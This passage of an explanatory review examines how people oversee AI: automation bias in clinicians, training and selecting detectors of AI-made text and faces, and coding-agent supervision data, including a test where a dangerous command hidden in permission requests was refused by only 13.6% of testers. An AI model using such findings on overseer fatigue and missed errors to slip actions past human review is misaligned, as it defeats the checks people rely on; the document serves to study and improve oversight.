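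Skill at reading X-rays without AI didn't reliably predict which radiologists the AI would help either. When the researchers measured unaided skill and improvement on the same X-rays, the AI seemed to help weaker radiologists more. But some people do badly on a first test partly through bad luck, and they tend to do better on a second test whether or not anyone helps them. When the researchers used separate X-rays for the two measurements, the link was small enough to be chance. Any claim that AI helps the weakest people most should be checked this way. Radiologists who were better without AI were usually still better with it.

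The mammogram and chest X-ray results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, while the chest X-ray researchers measured the average change across all cases. An experienced radiologist may be harder to mislead than a less experienced one and still gain no more from the AI overall, for instance because they also ignore some of its good advice.

### Eardrums and skin lesions

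Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants first decided, without advice, whether each ear was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind the eardrum, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then judged the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The suggestions were right for 18 photographs and wrong for 3.

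| Clinical experience | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy alone on the 3 photographs with wrong suggestions | Accuracy with AI on the same 3 | Confidence alone | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 64% | 74% | 35% | 17% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Up to 5 years | 61% | 73% | 40% | 24% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 to 10 years | 64% | 75% | 42% | 27% | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 11 years or more | 69% | 80% | 56% | 36% | 4.2 | 4.5 |

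Hedman and colleagues conclude that the wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, because this group's index of automation bias was slightly below 1. But these doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, about as much as the students' (18 points). They ended up more accurate than the students mainly because they had been more accurate before they saw the suggestions. They did lose proportionally less, keeping nearly two thirds of their original accuracy while the students kept about half. Neither comparison is very reliable, because there were only three photographs, all of them hard.

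The most experienced doctors were the most confident and also the most accurate, so experience had brought more than confidence. A six-point scale can't show whether they were overconfident, because a rating of 4.5 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Wrong advice weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25% while their average confidence stayed at 3.2. They were less confident about these photographs than about the other 18, for which their confidence with AI averaged 4.3, so a hospital that sent low-confidence cases to a second reader might have caught some of the errors.

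German dermatologists were much harder to influence. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 of them to judge whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant. After each answer, they saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their judgement. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

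| When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer | Swedish doctors and students | German dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion | 54% | 14% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after a right suggestion | 51% | 10% |

The dermatologists rejected most of the AI's bad advice and nearly all of its good advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to roughly 65%, whereas copying the AI would have given them 79%. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, partly because they trusted it less. This effect of experience was small and made no detectable difference to how much their accuracy improved. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience improved by 0.7 percentage points and the rest by 1.1.

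The dermatologists' long experience (15.5 years on average) is only one possible reason for the contrast. They gave their own view moments before seeing each suggestion, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The Swedish participants judged all 21 photographs before seeing any advice and may have forgotten their first answers. Some of their changes were probably inconsistency, because they also switched from a right answer to a wrong one 9% of the time when the AI agreed with them. The dermatologists also answered on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and the researchers counted answers near the middle as wrong, so an answer that moved slightly towards good advice often still counted as wrong.

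### X-rays of the arm and referrals for autism

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI system that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images. It was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of hands and arms. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, whose job is to take such X-rays. Each judged whether anything was wrong in three examinations, first alone and then with the AI's help.

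When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students gained 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers 14.7. The students said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind 33% of the time, against 19% for the qualified radiographers. If the qualified radiographers really changed their minds less often but gained just as much from good advice, they were better at judging when to accept the AI's advice. But the sample was too small to establish this, and all the differences in accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance.

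Rainey and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI rather than how confident they were in themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Both groups seem to have noticed that the system was poor, but it still misled them.

An experiment on autism most closely matches the worry that training adds more confidence than accuracy. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave each of 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism assessment. For two of the four, software highlighted relevant behaviour in the record and suggested a decision.

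Across all the cases, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right 64% of the time and trainees 60%. That difference could easily be chance, but there were only about 40 decisions in each group, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage in accuracy. On a confidence scale from 0 ("not confident") to 2 ("very confident"), trained clinicians averaged 1.48 and trainees 0.92, a difference too large to be chance. When trained clinicians used the software, their confidence averaged 1.50 both when its suggestion was right and when it was wrong.

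In the same experiment, when the advice was wrong, trained clinicians were right in four of six decisions (67%) and trainees in none of four. The wrong suggestions concerned only two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism. The result is therefore very weak evidence that training protects people from an AI system's errors.

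### Physicians who had studied AI

Knowing how AI fails might protect people from its errors better than knowing medicine does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

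Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed. Average scores were 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed recommendations scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

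The course clearly did not protect physicians from all errors. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Its main comparison also did not separate physicians early in their careers from veterans.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by arguing that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might do just as badly after reading a colleague's mistaken letter, without any special faith in machines. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure the extent of automation bias, but comparing good and bad AI advice can't separate that bias from the ordinary effect of being misinformed.

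A group of physicians with no advice would show whether the flawed recommendations did harm or merely failed to help. A score of 73% in that group would suggest that the flawed recommendations had no effect, while a score of 80% would suggest that they made physicians do worse.

Even then, we wouldn't know whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. To find out, the researchers could give the same two sets of recommendations to more physicians and say that a senior colleague had written them. If the errors again lowered scores by 14 points, physicians would have deferred to AI no more than to a colleague. If they lowered scores by only 5 points, the other 9 would be due to something about advice from AI. The remedy may depend on the result, because warnings about AI could reduce misplaced faith in machines but would do little for physicians who don't check advice from anyone.

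A follow-up trial does not settle the dispute, because everyone in it received flawed AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and scored 7.6 points higher. Three other language models produced the ratings, so these physicians may have done better because those models had found some of the errors for them.

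### The same label from a computer or a person

An earlier experiment on face matching included the comparisons that the diagnosis trials lacked. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that they did to "absolutely certain" that they didn't. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of these volunteers that the labels came from a computer, and told the rest that they came from a human. Each pair carried a "same" label for half of the people who saw labels and a "different" label for the other half.

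The labels shifted people's answers by a full step on the scale. The shift was equally large whether the label supposedly came from a human or a computer, even though volunteers had said they trusted computers more than humans to identify people. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point, although these volunteers were members of the public, and a two-word label is very different from a page of fluent medical reasoning.

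Howard and colleagues also found that the labels did not change sensitivity, which is how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching faces. The labels did shift the threshold, so that after a "same" label people needed less resemblance to call two faces a match. This is evidence against an earlier team's suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have reduced sensitivity.

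When face recognition software wrongly declares a match, it makes an officer more likely to see one, which is a problem for anyone who counts on a human to catch the software's mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that people in earlier experiments were more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and that the teams of human and software fell well short of what they could have achieved. An ideal human partner would correct the software's errors and defer to it when their own judgment was wrong.

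People also rely more on the software when they can see less for themselves. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) reports that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces were masked. A radiologist who struggles to interpret a mammogram may be in a similar position, which would explain why the inexperienced group in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was so easily misled.

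### Why the results seem to disagree

Four of the medical experiments report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice and for people of different experience.

| Experiment | Less experienced group | AI right | AI wrong | More experienced group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
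| Hedman and colleagues | Medical students | 83% | 17% | Doctors with 11 years or more | 87% | 36% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Student radiographers | 57% | 49% | Qualified radiographers | 65% | 64% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Trainees | 69% | 0% | Trained clinicians | 56% | 67% |

The more experienced group did better on the AI's errors in all four experiments. Each result is weak on its own because the numbers were small (five radiologists, three photographs, three examinations per person and ten decisions). Together they make it likely that people who know the subject well are harder to mislead. The theory of expertise predicts this for errors that contradict knowledge of the subject. In the ear experiment, the more experienced group had most of its advantage before seeing any advice, so that part came from knowing about ears rather than from skill in handling AI.

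In three of the experiments, the experienced group also did at least as well when the AI was right, which suggests better judgement and not just a habit of rejecting advice. But the trained clinicians in the autism experiment did worse with good advice, and experienced dermatologists followed advice less, whether it was good or bad. Some experienced people may therefore catch more errors only because they reject more advice overall.

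Whether that habit improves overall accuracy depends on how good the AI is. Suppose a sceptical overseer catches 50% of the AI's errors and rejects 15% of its right answers, while a more trusting one catches 27% and rejects 5%. Both have about the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 1). If the AI is right 60% of the time, the sceptic ends up with the right answer in 71% of cases and the trusting overseer in 68%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the sceptic gets 82% and the trusting overseer 88%. (This assumes that each case has two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one.)

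The same scepticism could thus help a veteran judge one version of a system and hurt with the next. According to Medical Economics, an American trade magazine, highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to overrule algorithms that are known to be more accurate. The accuracy they lose by doing so would grow as AI improves.

Resisting bad advice, gaining from good advice and being right overall are therefore different outcomes, and results for one may not hold for the others. This explains much of the disagreement among the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues. In nine studies, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. In six it helped non-experts more, and in two it helped experts more. The studies also defined experts differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training.

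The review found clearer signs that experts are more skeptical of AI advice than non-experts. In four of the five studies that measured trust or perceived helpfulness, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful. Experts followed its advice less often in five of ten studies, and the other five found no clear difference. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that expertise mainly affects how readily people accept AI advice, and that the result depends on how good they are compared with the AI. A novice who is much less accurate than the AI has far more to gain from its advice than an expert who is already more accurate than it.

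Experts can still gain a lot from AI on hard cases. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, notes that junior doctors tend to benefit most from right suggestions and suffer most from wrong ones. But in its own test, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases with AI's help. Despite their experience, they were evidently missing a lot without the AI.

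Hardly any of this research can show whether people get better at catching an AI system's errors as they work with it. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, only one followed people over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Three used language models, and most of the others used systems that gave a simple verdict or probability. Even feedback might not be enough, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

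## Experiments on training and selecting people to check AI

An employer that wants better overseers can train the ones it has, wait for them to learn from using AI, or test many people and keep the best. Most experiments on these options test a related skill, which is telling text, faces and photographs made by AI from real ones. This skill may not carry over to finding an AI system's mistakes, because an AI-written article can be entirely correct. But the experiments can still show how people learn, because the researchers know the right answer in every case. They can also show how long the learning stays useful, because new AI models lose old giveaways much as they stop making old errors.

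### Learning from everyday use

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers judged whether articles came from American newspapers and magazines or from a language model given the same titles. The first batch contained 30 articles by people and 30 by GPT-4o.

Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing. They spotted 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, so they were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing. The other five often used AI to write or edit. They spotted 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI, so they were right about 95% of the time. Yet the two groups' average confidence was similar, at 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. Experience had raised accuracy much more than confidence, the reverse of what the autism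 experiment suggested about clinicians.

Russell and colleagues used a tiny sample and did not choose it at random. Of the five people they began with, only a freelancer who edited AI text every day did well. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the freelancer's, and all four did about as well. Five strong performers are better evidence than one, but people who edit for a living may read more closely than others whether or not they use AI.

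The frequent users knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One noticed the recurring names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. The inexperienced group mistakenly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, but people make more.

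Nobody told the freelancers during the experiment whether they were right. But people who edit a chatbot's text know that a chatbot wrote it, so the freelancers' work had probably given them thousands of examples whose source they knew. An overseer looking for mistakes doesn't get this help, because the AI's wrong answers look like its right ones.

Using AI often may not make people better at recognising its output. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found no link between how often 254 Czech speakers used AI and how well they recognised its writing. The paper also describes a study of teachers marking students' essays, in which experienced teachers were slightly better than new ones at recognising AI's work among the good essays but failed with the weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly. Both groups were overconfident.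 In the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, the psychologist Amy Dawel warns that playing with popular AI tools can give people false confidence about spotting AI faces, because the most advanced face generators are far more realistic.

### When the model changes

Russell and colleagues also tested whether the five frequent users could recognise the work of other models. The later batches included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and by o1-pro with instructions to avoid the clues the five had said they looked for. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once.

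One of the five, however, judged all 60 articles in the Claude batch correctly but spotted only 5 of o1-pro's 30 articles, and none of the 30 in which it avoided the clues. The other four each spotted at least 26 of the 30 in both o1-pro batches. The reader who failed took the newer model's contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The theory of learning predicts this kind of failure in people who rely on a model's telltale signs, although one person is very little evidence. An employer who had hired on the Claude batch alone would have picked this reader as one of the two best.

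### Feedback after each answer

Milička and colleagues designed their experiment to test the effect of feedback. Each participant saw 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and had to say which was which. A randomly chosen half learnt the answer after every pair, while the rest learnt only their total score at the end. The first group got 65.1% right and the second 55.4%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next with feedback, but did not rise without it.

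Average confidence was practically the same in both groups, but feedback changed when people were confident. When they gave the highest confidence rating, people without feedback were right less than half the time, while those with feedback did much better. Several people without feedback were wrong nearly every time, probably because they had settled on a false theory and nothing had contradicted it. The experiment lasted one session and used one model, so it can't show whether the gains would persist or carry over to other models.

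Feedback alone helped less when people had to spot fake images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly gave 1,200 Americans either no training or one of five kinds: written tips, tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. The best training improved people's ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them doubt real ones. Practice with feedback, but without advice on what to look for, produced no reliable gain. After two weeks, the benefits had gone.

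The two results may differ because the experiments used different material. A dull style runs through a whole passage, so 17 pairs may be enough to reveal it, whereas the flaws in fake photographs vary, from a strange hand in one to an impossible shadow in the next. If so, overseers whose AI makes many different kinds of mistake will need someone to point the mistakes out.

### Short courses on artificial faces

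People find some artificial faces more convincing than real ones, so they do worse than chance at telling them apart. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tried to correct this with five minutes of training. Trainees saw artificial faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback after each. Ordinary people with the training spotted 51% of artificial faces, compared with 31% for those without it. Trained super-recognisers spotted 64%, compared with 41% for untrained ones.

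Some of that improvement came from trained people becoming more likely to call any face fake. The improvement is smaller when measured by sensitivity (d′), which corrects for this tendency.

| Average sensitivity (d′) | No training | Five minutes' training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A d′ of zero means guessing, and a negative d′ means that people called real faces fake more often than they called artificial faces fake. Training therefore raised ordinary people's performance only to the level of guessing. Untrained super-recognisers did about as well. Only trained super-recognisers could do the task at all well. The super-recognisers had qualified on tests with photographs of real people, so their talent carried over to a task they had not been chosen for.

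Gray and colleagues compared separate groups rather than testing the same people before and after training, and they did not test anyone again later. They expect training on visible faults to help less as generators improve. They cite two earlier experiments on passport photographs that blend two people's faces, where training worked when the blending had left blurred hair and jawlines but not when the researchers had cleaned these up.

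Other teams teach features that a software update is less likely to remove. The course in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* combines advice on which features are informative with practice on examples. In four experiments with 661 people, trainees' performance rose from worse than guessing to better than guessing, and those who took a shortened version were still better than guessing 20 days later. Trainees recognised more of the artificial faces and mistook fewer real faces for artificial ones, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Computer models that used the same cues were 94% accurate, better than the trainees. This weakens the case for training overseers with a list of warning signs, because software may apply the list more reliably than they do.

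In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) drew people's attention to overall impressions of a face. Artificial faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and less memorable than real ones. All 45 trainees improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice could not explain the gain. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the team had yet to find out whether the skill works on faces from other generators, or how to make it last.

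### Trained analysts

Most of these trainees were volunteers with no professional stake in the task. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk on the faults in AI-made photographs. Each analyst judged one set of 40 photographs before the talk and another set of 40 after it, and half of the analysts saw the sets in the opposite order. The researchers could therefore compare trained and untrained people on the same photographs, so they would not mistake an easier second set for learning.

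Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a plausible range of 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts had too often called fake. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, and the threshold for calling a picture fake hardly moved. Nearly all of the clear improvement was on portraits. The second test took place within the same 90 minutes, so the study did not measure how long the gain lasted.

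Before the talk, analysts with no experience in digital forensics (the technical examination of electronic evidence) scored 63%, those with up to a year's experience scored 75%, and those with more than a year scored 74%. Scores again levelled off early, though each group had only about ten people. The talk seemed to help the inexperienced most, by 9 points, compared with 2 points for those with more than a year's experience. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the pictures came, so the analysts as a group had no advantage before the talk.

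### Courses that passport staff and police take

Many agencies treat attendance at a face-matching course as proof of competence. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven such courses and tested four, comparing trainees with people who had taken unrelated or ineffective training.

Two one-hour online courses did not make 60 students more accurate at comparing faces. Nor did a half-day course improve the accuracy of 204 staff of an Australian government agency, who had compared faces at work for seven years on average. Yet 93% of them believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the comparison group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts. The half-day course apparently increased people's confidence in their ability without improving their accuracy.

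After a three-day course for a British police service, the 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs, reaching 93%. They did not improve on a test made to resemble their own casework, with poor images such as stills from security cameras. They scored 72% on that test after the course, and students who had not taken the course scored 71%.

All eleven courses included exercises with feedback, so a little feedback is evidently not enough. Towler and colleagues suggest that forensic examiners, who do better than other staff, may gain more from years of correction by a senior colleague than from courses. They cite an experiment in which people who were poor at matching faces improved after working with a partner who was good at it. The tests took place straight after the half-day course and the day after the three-day one, so they would have missed any benefit that took months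 to appear.

### Teaching people where an AI system fails

Someone who will work with one AI system could study that system's mistakes instead of AI in general. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an introductory session in which people make decisions on chosen cases with an AI's help and receive feedback. The method assumes that people judge a new case by the most similar one they remember, so it picks examples that show where the AI stops being reliable. For instance, if a tool reads scans from one machine badly, the session might pair a failure from that machine with a success from another.

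About half of the participants who took the session worked out where the AI failed, and they made better decisions. Working this out is closer to an overseer's job than judging faces is. But the people who managed it may have been more able to begin with, and the other half didn't manage it. What they learnt also applies to only one system, and its replacement may fail in different places. General courses on AI don't teach people where a particular system fails. The physicians, for example, still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of AI training.

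### Why the best scorers fall back

If training is unreliable, an employer may prefer to look for people who are already good. David White, who led the passport studies, recommended this for face matching in a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop*. The wide differences between people appear to be mostly inherited. Training can still help, since Gray and colleagues found that it benefited talented and ordinary people by similar amounts.

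Overseers selected for high test scores usually perform worse afterward than those scores suggest. Suppose 100 overseers take a test with 25 planted errors. Their true catch rates average 60%, and about two thirds of them lie between 50% and 70%. With so few errors, luck typically raises or lowers a score by 10 points. The top fifth would average about 79% on this test. On an equally hard test the next day, they would average about 70%, even though none of them had become worse at catching errors.

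This is regression to the mean. The top fifth got there partly through skill and partly through luck, and only the skill carries over to the second test. In general,

$$\text{expected retest score} = \text{average} + r \times (\text{first score} - \text{average})$$

where r, the test's reliability, is the share of the variation in scores (measured as variance) that comes from real differences between people. Here r is about 0.52. With 100 planted errors it would be 0.81, and the top fifth would fall only from 76% to 73%. A longer test therefore finds slightly better people and exaggerates their ability much less.

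The same arithmetic can make a worthless course look useful. The bottom fifth would score about 41% on the first test and 50% on the second, so a manager who sent only them on the course would see a gain of 9 points. If the manager sent the top fifth instead, the same course would appear to do harm.

Even a reliable test may not measure the skill that the job requires. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super‐recognizers*, simulated selecting people with ideal laboratory tests and found that this would improve accuracy only modestly. They also knew of no evidence at the time that high laboratory scores translated directly into good work elsewhere. Super-recognisers' advantage can also shrink as AI improves. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports on an experiment in which super-recognisers judged 57.3% of faces correctly and other people 50.7%.

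### What the forecasting tournaments separated

The largest experiment on training and selecting judges concerned world politics. The US intelligence community sponsored a competition in which university teams put probabilities on future events. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people had made about 199 events over two years. Some did very well while others might as well have guessed, and each person's accuracy was surprisingly consistent over the two years, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*

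The winning team in the tournament tested three ways of improving judgement, which *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) calls training, teaming and tracking. Unlike most overseers, the forecasters always found out eventually whether they were right. They were also well above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

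Training taught forecasters to correct common biases, start from how often similar events had happened before, and average several estimates. Working in teams let them share information and debate their reasons. Both helped. Teams were about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. The researchers could estimate what training and teamwork each contributed because they could give them to some forecasters and not others.

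Tracking meant putting the top 2% of forecasters after the first year together in elite teams. Regression to the mean should have lowered their scores the next year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that it did not, two years in a row. Skill must therefore have played a large part in their first scores. But the elite forecasters also gained excellent teammates, who may have helped them as much as their own talent did. To measure the value of selection alone, the researchers would have needed to have some of the top 2% work alone and compare them with the rest.

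### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody has run a similar test on people who look for an AI system's mistakes. Such a test could begin with 200 overseers who check the same outputs, some with planted errors, and rate their confidence in each answer. A random half would then practise on further outputs and learn after each one whether they had been right. The other half would practise on the same outputs without feedback, to show how much practice alone helps. Everyone would then take a second test on new outputs of equal difficulty. Half the people would take the two tests in the opposite order, as in Kamali and colleagues' experiment with photographs. After a few months, everyone would take a third test on the outputs of a new model.

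To measure the effect of selection, the researchers would take the top fifth of scorers on the first test and look only at their later scores. The catch rates below are invented, with false alarms held constant.

| Catch rate | First test | Second test, same model | Third test, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone without feedback | 60% | 62% | 52% |
| Everyone with feedback | 60% | 70% | 54% |
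| Top fifth, without feedback | 79% | 72% | 62% |
| Top fifth, with feedback | 79% | 80% | 64% |

On the second test, feedback adds 8 points (70% against 62%) and selection adds 10 (72% against 62%), less than the 19-point lead on the first test. The top fifth's scores of 79% and 80% are close because feedback made up for the luck they lost, not because it taught them almost nothing. On the new model, feedback adds only 2 points while selection still adds 10, so in this example people had mostly learnt the old model's habits. If feedback had still added 8 points and the selected group had lost its lead, the employer should train everyone again and ignore the old test scores. The confidence ratings would show whether feedback had also improved calibration.

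The choice would also depend on how many candidates there are. To fill 20 posts from the top fifth, a company has to test 100 people who are all willing to do the job. A hospital with six radiologists can't do that, and will have to get the best work it can from those six.

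## What happens to overseers who use AI for months

Training experiments last from an afternoon to a few weeks, but people oversee AI at work for months or years. The largest records of their behaviour come from the makers of coding agents, whose software logs when a user approves an action or stops the agent. These logs cover far more people than any experiment but rarely show whether the user was right. Hospitals keep better records of accuracy, and a few have compared doctors' work before and after introducing AI.

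### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how these habits change with use. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.)

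Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Someone who approves every action in advance seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 57% of the programmers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when it departed from what they had asked for.

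The figures also fit growing complacency. A user who has seen the agent succeed hundreds of times may stop reading what it does and interrupt mostly for other reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

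Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions were justified or which errors users let through, so nobody can tell which of the two readings is correct. The invented figures below show how the same rise in interruptions could accompany either better or worse supervision. They leave out errors that users stop by refusing permission.

| In 1,000 turns | New user | Experienced user with better aim | Complacent experienced user |
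|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by the agent | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions that stop a serious error | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 80% | 30% |

Experience may not have caused the change. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may have needed time to change the default settings. Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The data on approvals and interruptions cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its findings in February must have averaged about five a day.

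Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As an agent improves, its users can intervene less without supervising any worse, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight, whether it rises or falls.

### Approval fatigue

A person who has to approve hundreds of small actions may stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

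A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 97% of them. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

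These testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The test measured fatigue within one session, and a night's rest may undo much of it.

The catch rate may have fallen from 17% to 5% because testers became more reluctant to refuse any command, as baggage screeners do when weapons are rare, rather than because tiredness made them worse at recognising danger. Suppose they refuse 3% of harmless commands early in a session, the same share of requests that ordinary users refuse, and only 0.5% later. Their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.93 both times. People who have lost sensitivity may need a rest, but people who have become reluctant to refuse may do better with fewer requests, each more likely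 to matter.

Users object more often when the agent asks about something larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In some of the plan rejections, users probably changed their minds rather than caught a mistake, because a plan is more open to discussion than a single command.

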